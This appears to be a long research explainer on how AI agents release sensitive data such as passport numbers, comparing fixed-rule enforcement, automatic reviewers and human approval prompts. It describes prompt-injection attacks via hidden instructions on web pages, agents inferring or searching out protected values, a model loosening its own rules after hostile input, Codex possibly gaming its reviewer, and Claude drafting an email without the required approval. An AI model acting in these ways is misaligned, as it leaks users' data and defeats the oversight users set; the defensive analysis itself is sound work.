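*让AI卖个70元的键盘，结果它把陌生人招上门了*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, adds details from the chat with the buyer that help to estimate the burden of a prompt. The keyboard's asking price was 15 Canadian dollars. The seller's side refused to meet elsewhere and insisted on pickup, so it had to release the address. The buyer agreed to come between 8 and 10 that evening and had a half-hour drive.

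The sale was arranged hours in advance, so Robb would have had some time to answer a prompt that named the buyer, the price and the time and asked whether to send his address. If he had approved by early evening, the sale could have gone ahead on schedule. If he had been too busy to answer, the buyer might have lost interest, and Robb would have lost a sale worth at most 15 dollars. Without a prompt, he lost the sale anyway and received a bad rating, the buyer wasted about an hour on the road, and a stranger knew where Robb lived.

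The calculation would be different for someone who sells dozens of things a week, or for an item that several sellers offer at the same price, where the first to reply may get the sale. Muse could send fewer prompts by giving only the neighbourhood to people who are still asking questions, and requesting the exact address only after a buyer has agreed on a price and a time. Robb would then have had one prompt per likely sale instead of one per message.

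## Who or what decides that a release is legitimate?

A vault or broker can enforce a decision about who may have the user's passport number, but somebody has to make that decision. A release policy makes it in advance. For the flight booking, the policy could contain this rule:

| Part of the rule | Passport number |
|---|---|
| Recipient | The airline, through the passenger form on its own website |
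| Purpose | Booking the ticket that the user asked for today |
| Number of uses | One |
| Expiry | Midnight tonight |
| Any other request | Refuse |

A program that enforces this rule would keep the number from the fare-comparison sites and stop the agent from sending it to the airline again next month for a marketing survey.

But it would block some bookings that the user wants. If the airline's page crashes just after the agent submits the form, the agent has used its only release and can't try again. The cheapest seat might also be sold on a partner airline's website, which the rule doesn't list.

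Some harmful releases would still get through. Suppose an attacker has made a booking with the same airline, and a hidden instruction on a fare page sends the agent to that booking's passenger form, where it enters the user's passport number. The recipient is correct, this is the first use and it isn't midnight yet. The form looks just like the one for the user's own ticket, so a simple program wouldn't detect that the purpose is wrong. The attacker could then open the booking and read the number, if the airline's site displays it. Naming the booking in the rule would help, but an airline may not issue the booking reference until the passenger has filled in the form.

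### Checking the purpose

A program can compare web addresses, count uses and check the time, but it can't observe a purpose. If it relies on the agent to state one, an attacker who controls the agent can state an acceptable one. *AskWearables* (2026), a system that gives agents data from wearable devices, avoids this by fixing the purpose when the user consents. Each of its five purposes, such as scheduling and sleep coaching, limits the types of data and the level of detail. If an agent later states a different purpose, the system records the statement and ignores it.

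The checks run in plain code before the system reads any data. The grant must belong to this agent and this user, cover everything the agent requests, and still be in force. When a grant allows only a low level of detail, the agent may learn that a reading is "below usual" but not the number. The designers prefer this to a refusal, which would encourage the agent to keep rephrasing its request.

A business can instead assign each of the agent's tools to a purpose and list the data that purpose requires, as a shop's policy does in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026). Looking up a customer for support requires an email address and an order number. A message asking the agent to collect a government ID for a refund breaks the policy, because refunds don't require one. But the airline's passenger form serves the same purpose whoever made the booking, so this method wouldn't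 stop the attack above either.

### How a wish becomes a rule

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses the example of a passport number to show why one rule can't suit everyone. A company might allow its agent to send passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule would frustrate a user who books through a specialist travel service, but would be too permissive for someone who never wants an agent to share the number.

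One survey covers 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 that let permissions differ between users. Its taxonomy separates how the user states a policy, how the policy becomes rules, and how the system enforces those rules.

| Choice | Options, from least user control to most |
|---|---|
| Stating the policy | No way to state one; ordinary language; security labels; a fixed list of answers; structured rules; any program the user can write |
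| Turning it into rules | No input from the user; a model predicts the rules; a model translates the user's words; ordinary software translates them; the system uses the user's policy exactly as written |
| Enforcing the rules | No known mechanism; the tool's maker enforces them; a model judges each action; a model writes checking code for each task; a model writes it once from the policy; ordinary software checks; the user decides each time |

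GAAP lets users set a policy by choosing from a fixed list of answers (allow, deny or "just once") when it prompts them about a release. The list is quick to use but can't express a condition like "until midnight". AgentSpec accepts any rule that the user can write as code, but most people can't write rules that way.

*AC4A* (2026) describes a system in which a model turns a user's request, such as "grant access to the calendar for July", into a formal permission. The user can check the permission and correct any misreading before it takes effect. Removing a permission later may not end the access, because another permission may overlap with it. Other systems predict permissions from context, and *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) proposes asking the user only when the prediction is uncertain.

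*Progent* (2025) checks each tool call against a set of rules before the call runs. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on the details of the call, so it could allow the form-filling tool to use the passport number only at the airline's web address. Ordinary software does the checking, and the same call under the same rules always gets the same result.

Predictable rules can still be incorrect. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete rules by hand, which is easy to get wrong. Progent can also have a model write the rules and update them as the agent works, but a hostile tool result might then cause the model to loosen them.

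### What the survey found

Michael and Roesner looked for systems that require little work from the user, have formally grounded rules and enforce them predictably. Formally grounded rules are defined precisely enough to analyse mathematically, for example in a typed language or with a set of security labels.

Michael and Roesner found that twelve systems required little work from users, eleven had formally grounded rules and twelve had predictable enforcement, but none had all three. Of the twelve that required little work, five also had predictable enforcement and two had formally grounded rules. Michael and Roesner argue that a system with all three must be achievable because several already have two, though nobody had built one. Only six systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

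They then tested five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. The agents tended either to prompt users often or to rely on automatic review that gave users little control. In chat mode, ChatGPT asked before every action that a permission covered, and the testers found no way to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, which uses a remote browser, they couldn't set permissions at all, and ChatGPT opened Gmail freely.

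Claude had a setting called "Needs approval", but it sometimes created an email draft without asking. When the testers asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. Codex had a clearly labelled option for automatic review. The option was off by default and applied either to every tool in a session or to none.

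The products have changed since the main tests in late May and early June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, automatic review is now the default in Claude Code on several plans. In the browser, Anthropic offers three named modes: approve every action, have Claude review actions automatically, or skip all checks. Automatic review is the default in the Cowork side panel. The new mode names make it clearer who reviews an action, but the defaults have moved away from asking the user.

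### A ceiling set by the data's owner

The person responsible for a company's passport records and the person building an agent may want different rules. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) proposes two levels of policy, as part of a system called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE). The data's owner writes a policy that sets the most any agent may do. Each agent can also have its own policy, which can only narrow the owner's.

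At the travel agency, for example, the owner might let agents read passport numbers only for passengers who fly within the next week. The builder of an agent that compares fares could remove passport numbers from its view altogether. If the builder instead wrote a rule that gave the agent every passenger's number, the owner's limit would still apply. In symbols:

$$\mathcal{T}(\Pi_{S,A}) \subseteq \mathcal{T}(\Pi_S)$$

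$\Pi_S$ is the result of applying only the owner's policy, and $\Pi_{S,A}$ is the result of applying both the owner's and the agent's policies. $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of exchanges that each result allows. Adding an agent policy can therefore only remove exchanges from the set.

OBPE sits between the agent and the company's systems. It can refuse a request, narrow it or hold it for a decision by someone outside the agent. When the data comes back, OBPE removes forbidden records and fields before the model reads them. OBPE gets the calling agent's identity from the platform, so an agent can't avoid its own policy by claiming to be another one.

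Millstone and colleagues, who work for Redpanda Data, tested a simplified version of the company's production system. They used 71 tasks on imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests. Agents built on four models had six data-handling rules in their prompts and ran with and without OBPE. The researchers counted a failure if protected data entered the model context, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or the agent completed a forbidden change.

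| Outcome | Rules in the prompt | The same rules plus OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Security failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Agent did what the user asked | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent did useful work without a leak or forbidden change | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt rules made agents reveal less protected data in their answers but did little to keep it out of the context. Protected data entered the context 52.1% of the time with the rules and 55.1% without them.

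Part of the fall in completed tasks was intentional, because the policy refused or held the requested action in 12 of the 71 tasks. But agents also completed only 71.7% of the tasks in which OBPE narrowed the request or trimmed the data. The researchers chose tasks in which the policy would usually have to intervene, so the results don't show how often OBPE would interfere with ordinary work.

OBPE also missed some leaks. In four trials, an agent worked out a protected email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another, the agent couldn't see the email field but could search by it, so it tried parts of addresses and reported how many records matched. An agent could probably uncover a passport number the same way, one character at a time, if the database let it search by that field.

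The ceiling can also be wrong. Software can detect rules that conflict, but it can't detect that the owner wrote "within a year" when they meant "within a week".

### How much of the enforcement has a proof

Michael and Roesner also complain that none of the 21 systems had formally verified enforcement, meaning a mathematical proof that the software enforces the rules correctly. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) partly address this in *Agenra*. They wrote the core of their system in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved properties of the same functions that check an agent's calls.

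The main example is an agent that should send the public part of a private report to Alice, once. The rules require the text to come from a trusted function that selects the public fields, and the address to come from a particular directory. A person can also approve one exact message for one use. The proofs show, among other things, that an agent can't exceed the limit on a permission or use one approval for two messages.

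A failed attempt counts towards the limit, because the software may be unable to detect whether the message went out. The passport rule above has the same drawback when the airline's page crashes.

The proofs don't cover the Python software that translates the policy for the core, passes calls to it and runs the tools. A mistake in the translation could make the core enforce the wrong rule, even if the core itself works correctly. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that none of their results "verifies the complete integration", so Michael and Roesner's complaint still holds for enforcement as a whole. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) proved properties of a policy engine for coding agents in November, but they too have to trust the software that works out what a command does.

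Agenra also can't enforce a rule that is missing from its policy. The original policy required the message to Alice to be public but didn't require its text to come from the report. When the researchers replayed calls from earlier tests, this policy allowed five messages with text from elsewhere. After they added a rule on the text's origin, Agenra rejected all five.

Widening a permission can block a release that used to be allowed. Suppose one permission allows a single release of the passport number to airline B, and the next allows one to airline A. Someone then widens the first to cover both airlines. Agenra uses the first permission that fits, so if the agent sends the number to A first, it uses up the only permission that covers B and can't book with B. It could also now send the number to A twice. Shivakumar and colleagues built a check for changes that break existing tasks. Out of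 51 test changes, it approved all 21 harmless ones and none of the 30 that broke something.

In the tests with attacks, one unprotected model made 15 unauthorised sends in 20 attempts. Agenra reduced this to zero, but so did a simpler guard that the researchers wrote by hand. The proofs do give more confidence that the checks work in untested cases.

### Fixed rules, people and models

Millstone and colleagues argue for fixed rules because a model that enforces its own limits also reads the text that may contain an attack. A successful injection can change how the model interprets both its task and its limits. Fixed rules stay the same whatever the agent reads, and people can inspect them beforehand. They fail in cases that whoever wrote them didn't foresee, and they keep failing in those cases until someone changes them. Users also write rules that are far too broad. Anthropic reports that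 nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written rules that allow commands in advance, and many of those rules let the agent run practically anything.

The argument for asking a person is that the right answer depends on what this user wants in this situation. The user may be the only one who knows that the partner airline is acceptable, or that they have changed their mind about the trip. Anthropic requires a person's approval for every action on some websites, whichever mode the user has chosen. People tend to make mistakes when they aren't paying attention or when the prompt leaves out the important fact. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that participants who set their own rules mostly chose to have the agent ask, then approved many actions that went beyond the task.

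Companies that use automatic reviewers argue that a model can consider context without interrupting anyone. Anthropic reports that users reject only 3% of permission requests, so their approval is often a formality. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that replaces the person in reviewing actions that exceed Codex's usual limits on files and network access. OpenAI says that Codex then stops for a person about 200 times less often, and that the reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it reviews. The approval rate doesn't show how many of those decisions were right.

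A model can at least consider whether a release suits its context, which a fixed rule handles badly. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) summarises contextual integrity, a theory in which the appropriateness of a flow of information depends on its sender, recipient, type and the terms on which it passes. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) applies this by asking a model whether it is appropriate for this person to share this fact with this recipient, through this channel, for this purpose. In its tests, this question did 8.7 percentage points better than asking only whether the fact identified someone other than the user.

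A model's errors are harder to predict. AgentPrivArena's designers replaced the written criterion but left in a worked example for the old one, and the model kept following the example. Yan asked Claude Sonnet 5 to label tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, so that users' rules could apply to them. When it labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five got different action labels on different runs. In a simulation, a rule that should have blocked a whole category missed 14% of the tools in it because the model had mislabelled them. OpenAI watches for attempts by Codex to game its reviewer, and ends a run after repeated refusals.

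For the passport number, the three would probably err in different places:

| Who decides | Real booking on a partner airline's site | Attacker's booking with the right airline |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Refuses, because the rule doesn't list the site | Allows it |
| Person | Allows it after recognising the partner | May allow it, because the prompt names the right airline |
| Model | Allows it if it connects the two airlines | May notice another passenger's name, or may believe the attacker's explanation |

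A system can combine fixed rules, a model's judgement and the user's decision, but the order matters. In Anthropic's Claude Code, rules that forbid an action apply in every mode, even the one that skips approvals, so the model's judgement can't override them. In a similar design, a fixed rule could keep the passport number away from unknown sites, a model could flag a booking in someone else's name, and the user would decide whether to add the partner airline as a recipient. If the model could add a recipient itself, a hidden instruction that fooled it would also remove the limit meant to contain the damage.

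## How much time does a release add, and what speed do users expect?

A fixed rule, a model and a person can each decide whether to release the passport number, but a rule takes a fraction of a second, a model takes a few seconds, and a person may take anything from ten seconds to several hours. The delay has up to four parts:

1. **Policy check:** software compares the request with the rules.
2. **Automatic review:** a model judges the request, if the system has a reviewer.
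3. **Authentication:** the user proves who they are, for example with a fingerprint or a code.
4. **Answer:** someone notices the request, reads it and decides.

Computers do the policy check and the review even when the user is away, but authentication and answering the approval request usually require a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) sorts safeguards by how they involve people. Of these kinds, only approval during the task pauses the agent for a human decision.

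### Milliseconds for a rule, seconds for a model

A policy check takes almost no time when it runs inside a local broker. The one that Jin and colleagues built added less than a quarter of a millisecond per request. A separate checking service takes longer. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports a median of 53 milliseconds for a cloud service, excluding network time, and 174 milliseconds for a local version that ran each check as a separate Python process. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) estimates that issuing a short-lived credential, if the vault also has to do so, adds tens of milliseconds.

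The agent is much slower than any of these checks. In tests for *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5.5 took 3.75 seconds per step, so even the 174-millisecond check would have added only about 5%.

Automatic reviewers take longer because most of them are language models too. The one in *SAFETY SENTRY* took 1.57 seconds per step, including the time to write a reason for its decision and, in doubtful cases, a question for the user. A simpler classifier took 0.15 seconds but answered only "safe" or "unsafe", so a person settling a doubtful case would have to work out the problem without help. The reviewer in *Parallax* (2026) took a median of 2.1 seconds, and 1% of its reviews took about 4.8 seconds or more. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) reports an average of 5.1 extra seconds per step and a worst case of 24, because its reviewer can make the agent rewrite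 its plan, sometimes repeatedly.

The effect on a whole task depends mainly on how often the system calls the reviewer:

- *StepGuard* (2026) made about four calls per task at 0.6 seconds each, which came to 7% of the total time.
- *AgentBouncer* (2026) made about eight decisions per coding task and lengthened the task from 60 seconds to 108. An older system in the same comparison made about 64 calls and added 356% to the time.
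- *Reinforced Agent* (2026) had a reviewer give the agent feedback throughout tasks of about 40 turns. The median task took 259 seconds instead of 116.

A system can save most of this time by calling the model only when fixed rules aren't enough to decide. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) called its model for 3.1% of decisions. Each call took 1.2 seconds, but the average delay per run was 0.07 seconds.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar arrangement. File reads and ordinary edits within a project skip the reviewer. The reviewer gives every other action a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about those it flags. Among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick stage flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. Anthropic doesn't say how long either stage takes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues,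 2026) says that OpenAI monitors the delay its reviewer adds to Codex, but gives no figure either.

### Proving who you are

Researchers have timed authentication for ordinary logins, which is a reasonable guide to the step an agent's user would go through. *User-to-PC Authentication Through Confirmation on Mobile Devices* (2025) timed people confirming a computer login on another device. *DuoLungo* (2026) measured the extra time taken by Duo, a service that adds a second login check. FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025) uses figures from nine large companies, including Amazon, Google and PayPal, to compare passkeys with other methods. *Evaluation of Risk-based Re-Authentication Methods* (2020) covers codes and links sent by email, and FF News reports timings for 3-D Secure card checks.

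| Method | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming on a smartwatch | 4.5 s (mean) | *User-to-PC Authentication Through Confirmation on Mobile Devices* |
| Confirming on a phone | 7.0 s (mean) | *User-to-PC Authentication Through Confirmation on Mobile Devices* |
| Duo | 7.8 s (mean) | *DuoLungo* |
| Passkey | 8.5 s (mean) | FIDO Alliance |
| Email verification, text-message code or social login | 31.2 s (mean) | FIDO Alliance |
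| Emailed code or link | 33.8 s (median) | *Evaluation of Risk-based Re-Authentication Methods* |
| Card payment with an early version of 3-D Secure | 37 s (mean) | FF News |

The FIDO Alliance's confidential survey covered only member companies, so its comparison may be biased toward passkeys. But the other studies also found that confirming on a device takes under ten seconds and fetching a code takes about half a minute. The failure rates may matter more to an agent's user than these times, because each failure means another attempt or an abandoned task. Passkey sign-ins succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 63% for the other methods.

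With emailed codes, a few people took much longer than the rest, which raised the mean to 71.9 seconds, more than double the median. Most of the delay came from waiting for the email and opening it.

The card-payment figure, from Ravelin, a company that sells fraud-detection software, is outdated because it describes an older version of 3-D Secure that asked the buyer for a password. Comparable timings for the current version don't seem to be public. Ravelin's *3D Secure, SCA & Global Payment Regulation Map* reports that 58% of payments worldwide and 62% in Europe went through without the customer doing anything from January to July 2025. When the bank challenged the customer, 76% of the challenges worldwide succeeded. An agent's payments may be challenged more often, especially if it shops from a browser that the bank doesn't recognise.

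### Waiting for someone to notice

All these timings come from people who had just tried to sign in or pay, and so were expecting the request. A person who gets an approval prompt from an agent also has to read it and decide. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed this part with 80 volunteers, who each answered 12 requests. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

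| What the prompt showed | Median time to decide |
|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps as well | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 33.2 s |

Organising the facts saved about five seconds compared with the log, but people still took twice as long as with the short description. The volunteers were sitting at the screen to answer requests, so these times exclude the delay before someone notices a request.

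No published study appears to isolate how much time releasing sensitive values adds to an agent's task. The largest unknown is how long people take to notice a request. *Mandato* (2026), a design for signed permissions, lists measurements still to be made, including the median time people take to confirm a request and the share of requests they abandon. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that evaluators record how long approvals take and, for agents that work more independently, how long people take to acknowledge a handover.

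The keyboard sale gives one rough indication, since Matt Robb didn't learn what had happened until late that night, after the buyer had left.

### A six-minute booking

A simple formula combines the parts of the delay:

$$T = W + \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i + p_i \times d_i)$$

$T$ is the expected length of the whole task and $W$ is the agent's own working time. For each release $i$, $c_i$ is the time for the machine's checks, including any automatic reviewer; $p_i$ is the chance that the release needs a person; and $d_i$ is the delay until that person has answered, including authentication.

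Suppose the agent needs six minutes to book the flight and asks the user before each of the four releases, so every $p_i$ is 1. The policy check takes 0.05 seconds, close to the cloud service's median. A user who is watching answers each request in 10 seconds, and one who is away takes 20 minutes. The six minutes, 10 seconds and 20 minutes are illustrative, not measured.

| Situation | Time added by the four releases | Whole booking |
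|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules decide, and nobody has to answer | 4 × 0.05 s | 6 min |
| The user is watching | 4 × (0.05 s + 10 s) | 6 min 40 s |
| The user is watching and spends 33 s on each request | 4 × (0.05 s + 33 s) | 8 min 12 s |
| The user is away | 4 × (0.05 s + 20 min) | 1 h 26 min |

The policy checks add a fifth of a second in every row. A reviewer that took five seconds per release would add 20 seconds in total. A user who was watching would notice that, since their own answers add only 40 seconds. It would hardly matter to a user who is away, whose booking takes an hour and a half, so faster checks do almost nothing for them.

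The third row uses a time close to the one Hossain and colleagues measured for the organised prompt. Ten seconds is enough to confirm a login on a phone, but their volunteers typically needed longer than that for even the shortest prompt.

The formula gives an average, which can be misleading when a person answers only some of the requests. Suppose fixed rules release the password, passport number and address, and the bank challenges the payment 42% of the time, in line with Ravelin's worldwide figure. If the user is away, the expected time is about 14 minutes:

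$$T = 360 + 4 \times 0.05 + 0.42 \times 1200 \approx 864 \text{ seconds}$$

In 58% of cases the agent would finish a booking in six minutes, and in the others it would need at least 26, so no single booking would take 14 minutes. A user who had got used to six-minute bookings might be surprised by a much longer one.

### Waits that overlap and waits that run out

The 86-minute total assumes that the user is away for 20 minutes four times. The agent will probably need the password, passport number, address and card within a few minutes of one another. If the user comes back for the first request and stays, they might answer the other three in 10 seconds each, and the booking would take 26.5 minutes. Grouping the requests would have a similar effect. The delay is longest when the user answers, puts the phone away and misses the next prompt a minute later.

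The formula also assumes that the agent does nothing while it waits. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the suspended action and lets the agent do other work until the answer arrives. This would help an agent that also had to find a hotel, but it helps less within the flight booking, because the agent can't fill in the passenger form in an account it hasn't opened.

Some requests also expire before the user answers. According to *The 3DS Oracle* (2026), a study of 3-D Secure, a card challenge in a browser times out after 10 minutes. If the user were away for 20 minutes, the payment would fail, and the agent would have to start it again, perhaps at a higher fare. The 20 minutes in the formula would then be the length of a failed attempt.

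### Watching the agent, or leaving it to work

Studies of response time mostly concern people waiting in front of a screen. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 people talked to virtual characters that replied at three speeds. Of these people, 31 preferred the character that replied after 1.5 seconds, and 33 disliked the one that took 6.5 seconds. If speed had made no difference, about 18 people would have chosen each speed.

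People seem more patient when they have given a text-based assistant a task. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) compared waits of 2, 9 and 20 seconds. About 27% of participants noticed a delay at 2 seconds, 66% at 9 and 82% at 20. But in their comments, about 45% said the delays had little or no effect on them, and another 31% took them as a sign that the AI was deliberating.

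These results suggest that someone watching an agent would tolerate a reviewer that takes two or even five seconds, especially if the screen showed that the agent was still working. They are much weaker evidence about approval prompts, because there the agent waits for the user.

A 10-second approval takes about 10 seconds of a user's time if they are watching the agent, since they are already looking at the right screen and know what the agent is doing. A user who delegated the booking so they could write a report has to stop writing, remember what the agent was doing, read the prompt, authenticate and find their place again. The formula gives 10 seconds in both cases if the user responds at once, because it measures the agent's delay, not the user's lost time.

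*DuoLungo* found no significant relationship between the delay a participant experienced and how usable they rated Duo. Participants described Duo as easy and quick but also annoying. These results hint that being interrupted at all may bother people more than waiting eight seconds instead of six.

Coding agents give some idea of how often such stops can occur. In what Trębacz and colleagues describe as an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed a person's approval without the automatic reviewer. At that rate, an agent that took 100 actions would have stopped about seven times. Anthropic reports that business users of its automatic reviewer submit about 25% more code changes than other users. Fewer interruptions may partly explain the difference, but the people who chose the automatic mode may already have been more productive.

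The agent's own delay can matter little to someone who has delegated a task. If the user plans to look at the booking in the evening, it makes no difference whether the agent finishes at 2:06 or 3:26, as long as the fare holds and nothing times out. But a user who comes back expecting a ticket will be frustrated to find that the agent has been stuck at the login page since 2:02, waiting for a password they could have typed in the afternoon.

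Companies that build agents report a similar tolerance for slow work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) asked developers for the longest delay they allowed their agents. The most common answer was minutes, followed by seconds, and 17% had set no limit. Developers said that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than giving the task to a colleague, and some agents ran in hourly or overnight batches. But developers of voice agents named delay as their biggest problem, because their users compare the agent with a human conversation. These are the views of developers, who mostly build agents for work, and a consumer who could book a flight in ten minutes may be less patient than a company that would otherwise need an employee for several hours.

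### What users of early agents disliked

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) is the closest study of consumers. The researchers watched 31 people use Operator and another browser-controlling agent, Manus, in one-hour video calls. The participants often used chatbots but had never used an agent. Each person thought aloud while attempting two tasks of up to 20 minutes, drawn from planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

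The 31 participants generally completed the tasks and rated both agents fairly well, but they felt the agents browsed far more slowly than they could search themselves. Shome and colleagues didn't have anyone do the tasks without an agent, so this is an impression and not a timed comparison. Breakdowns caused some of the slowness. Fourteen participants ran into at least one error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot, and Operator often froze without an error message.

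The speed findings are also out of date. OpenAI has since merged Operator into its ChatGPT agent, and models have improved a great deal. GPT-5.5 took 3.75 seconds per step in the *SAFETY SENTRY* tests. At that rate, an agent could take 96 steps in six minutes, although a real airline site would add loading time. A timed comparison between a current agent and a person booking the same flight would be more useful, but none seems to be available.

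The complaints about signing in may last longer. During the slides task, Operator repeatedly asked people to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides. Some misread this as a request to make the slides themselves. One participant told the agent "you're throwing the job back at me", and objected that it hadn't produced anything yet. Another didn't want to give it their Google account details.

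Everyone in the study had to watch the agent in order to think aloud about it, so they could answer each request at once. They still disliked being asked. A user who had left the agent to work would dislike it too, and might not notice the request until much later. A faster model would reach the sign-in page sooner, but would still have to stop there unless it had another way to sign in.

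## Do people judge approval requests well when there are many?

People who tried early agents disliked the interruptions, but approval prompts could still be worthwhile if they got people to stop bad releases. The best evidence comes from coding agents, because they request approval so often. In its manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that approving so many actions leads to approval fatigue.

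### One dangerous command in each session

To test how well people judge approval requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. It published the results on 7 August 2026, when it announced that automatic review would become the default. The testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

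The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Reviewer blocked the command | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column is relevant to having a person check whatever an automatic reviewer lets through. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed.

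The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's prompts, nearly all of which are presumably harmless. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, then late in a session they were barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

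Approval fatigue would explain such a decline but not most of the failures, since the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may have brought a habit of clicking through prompts from earlier work, and others may not have understood the commands. Either way, cutting 50 prompts to five might only bring people back to stopping one dangerous command in six. The decline may also be partly due to which testers reached the later prompts, since those who approve quickly probably reach their fiftieth prompt sooner than careful ones.

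### How far the result applies

Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and its announcement doesn't include how many harmless commands the testers and the reviewer would have blocked in the same test. The 89% is hard to judge without that figure, because a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%.

The setting could have made the human result better or worse. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad approval. But people may be more careful than usual when they know someone is evaluating them.

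Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026, from accounts that had opted in to data use. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. These sessions are closer to normal work, but a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs overall.

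The main limitation for just-in-time release is that the prompts were about commands. Even a programmer can find a shell command hard to read, but most people understand a request to send their passport number to an airline. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often someone would stop a bad release of a password or card number.

The software developer Simon Willison accepted on his blog the next day that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that the reviewer would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. For example, he couldn't see how any version of the reviewer would catch a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before running the tests, using a program that actually steals data.

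Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Brokered use applies the same idea to secrets. If the agent's software can't reach the airline password, a user who carelessly approves a bad command doesn't expose it.

### 3% of commands, 39% of plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission prompts, according to the August announcement, or 93% according to the March article. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most requests may deserve approval. But users do push back when asked about something else, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

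One explanation is that people know enough to judge a plan. In the flight booking, the agent's plan might be to buy a Tuesday ticket for €240 with no checked bag. A user who needs to fly on Wednesday would see the mistake at once. The later request to give the airline a passport number would look the same for either day, so the user could read it carefully and still approve the wrong trip.

However, the comparison doesn't show that people would catch an attack in a plan. People often reject a plan only because they want a different approach, and plans may be wrong more often than single commands. Users also approve plans early, so if a hostile fare page misleads the agent halfway through the task, the approved plan won't include what the agent does next.

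How a prompt describes an action also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval for everything. Because the reports cover only incidents, they can't show how often such approvals end well.

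Many users have stopped answering prompts one by one. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have ever turned off Claude Code's permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Users with rules that allow commands in advance may also never see the prompt meant to protect them. Nearly half of command-line users already had such rules, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

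Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a more favourable interpretation. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

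That is a sensible way to supervise code changes, since a developer can usually undo a bad edit. It works badly for sensitive values because the agent may already have sent the home address or passport number by the time the user interrupts, and the user can't get it back.

### How practitioners say they decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether they recognised the same patterns. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permission requests, and each could report more than one habit.

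| What they reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Reading permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skimming them | 33.6% |
| Approving by default | 20.6% |
| Becoming less careful over time | 33.6% |
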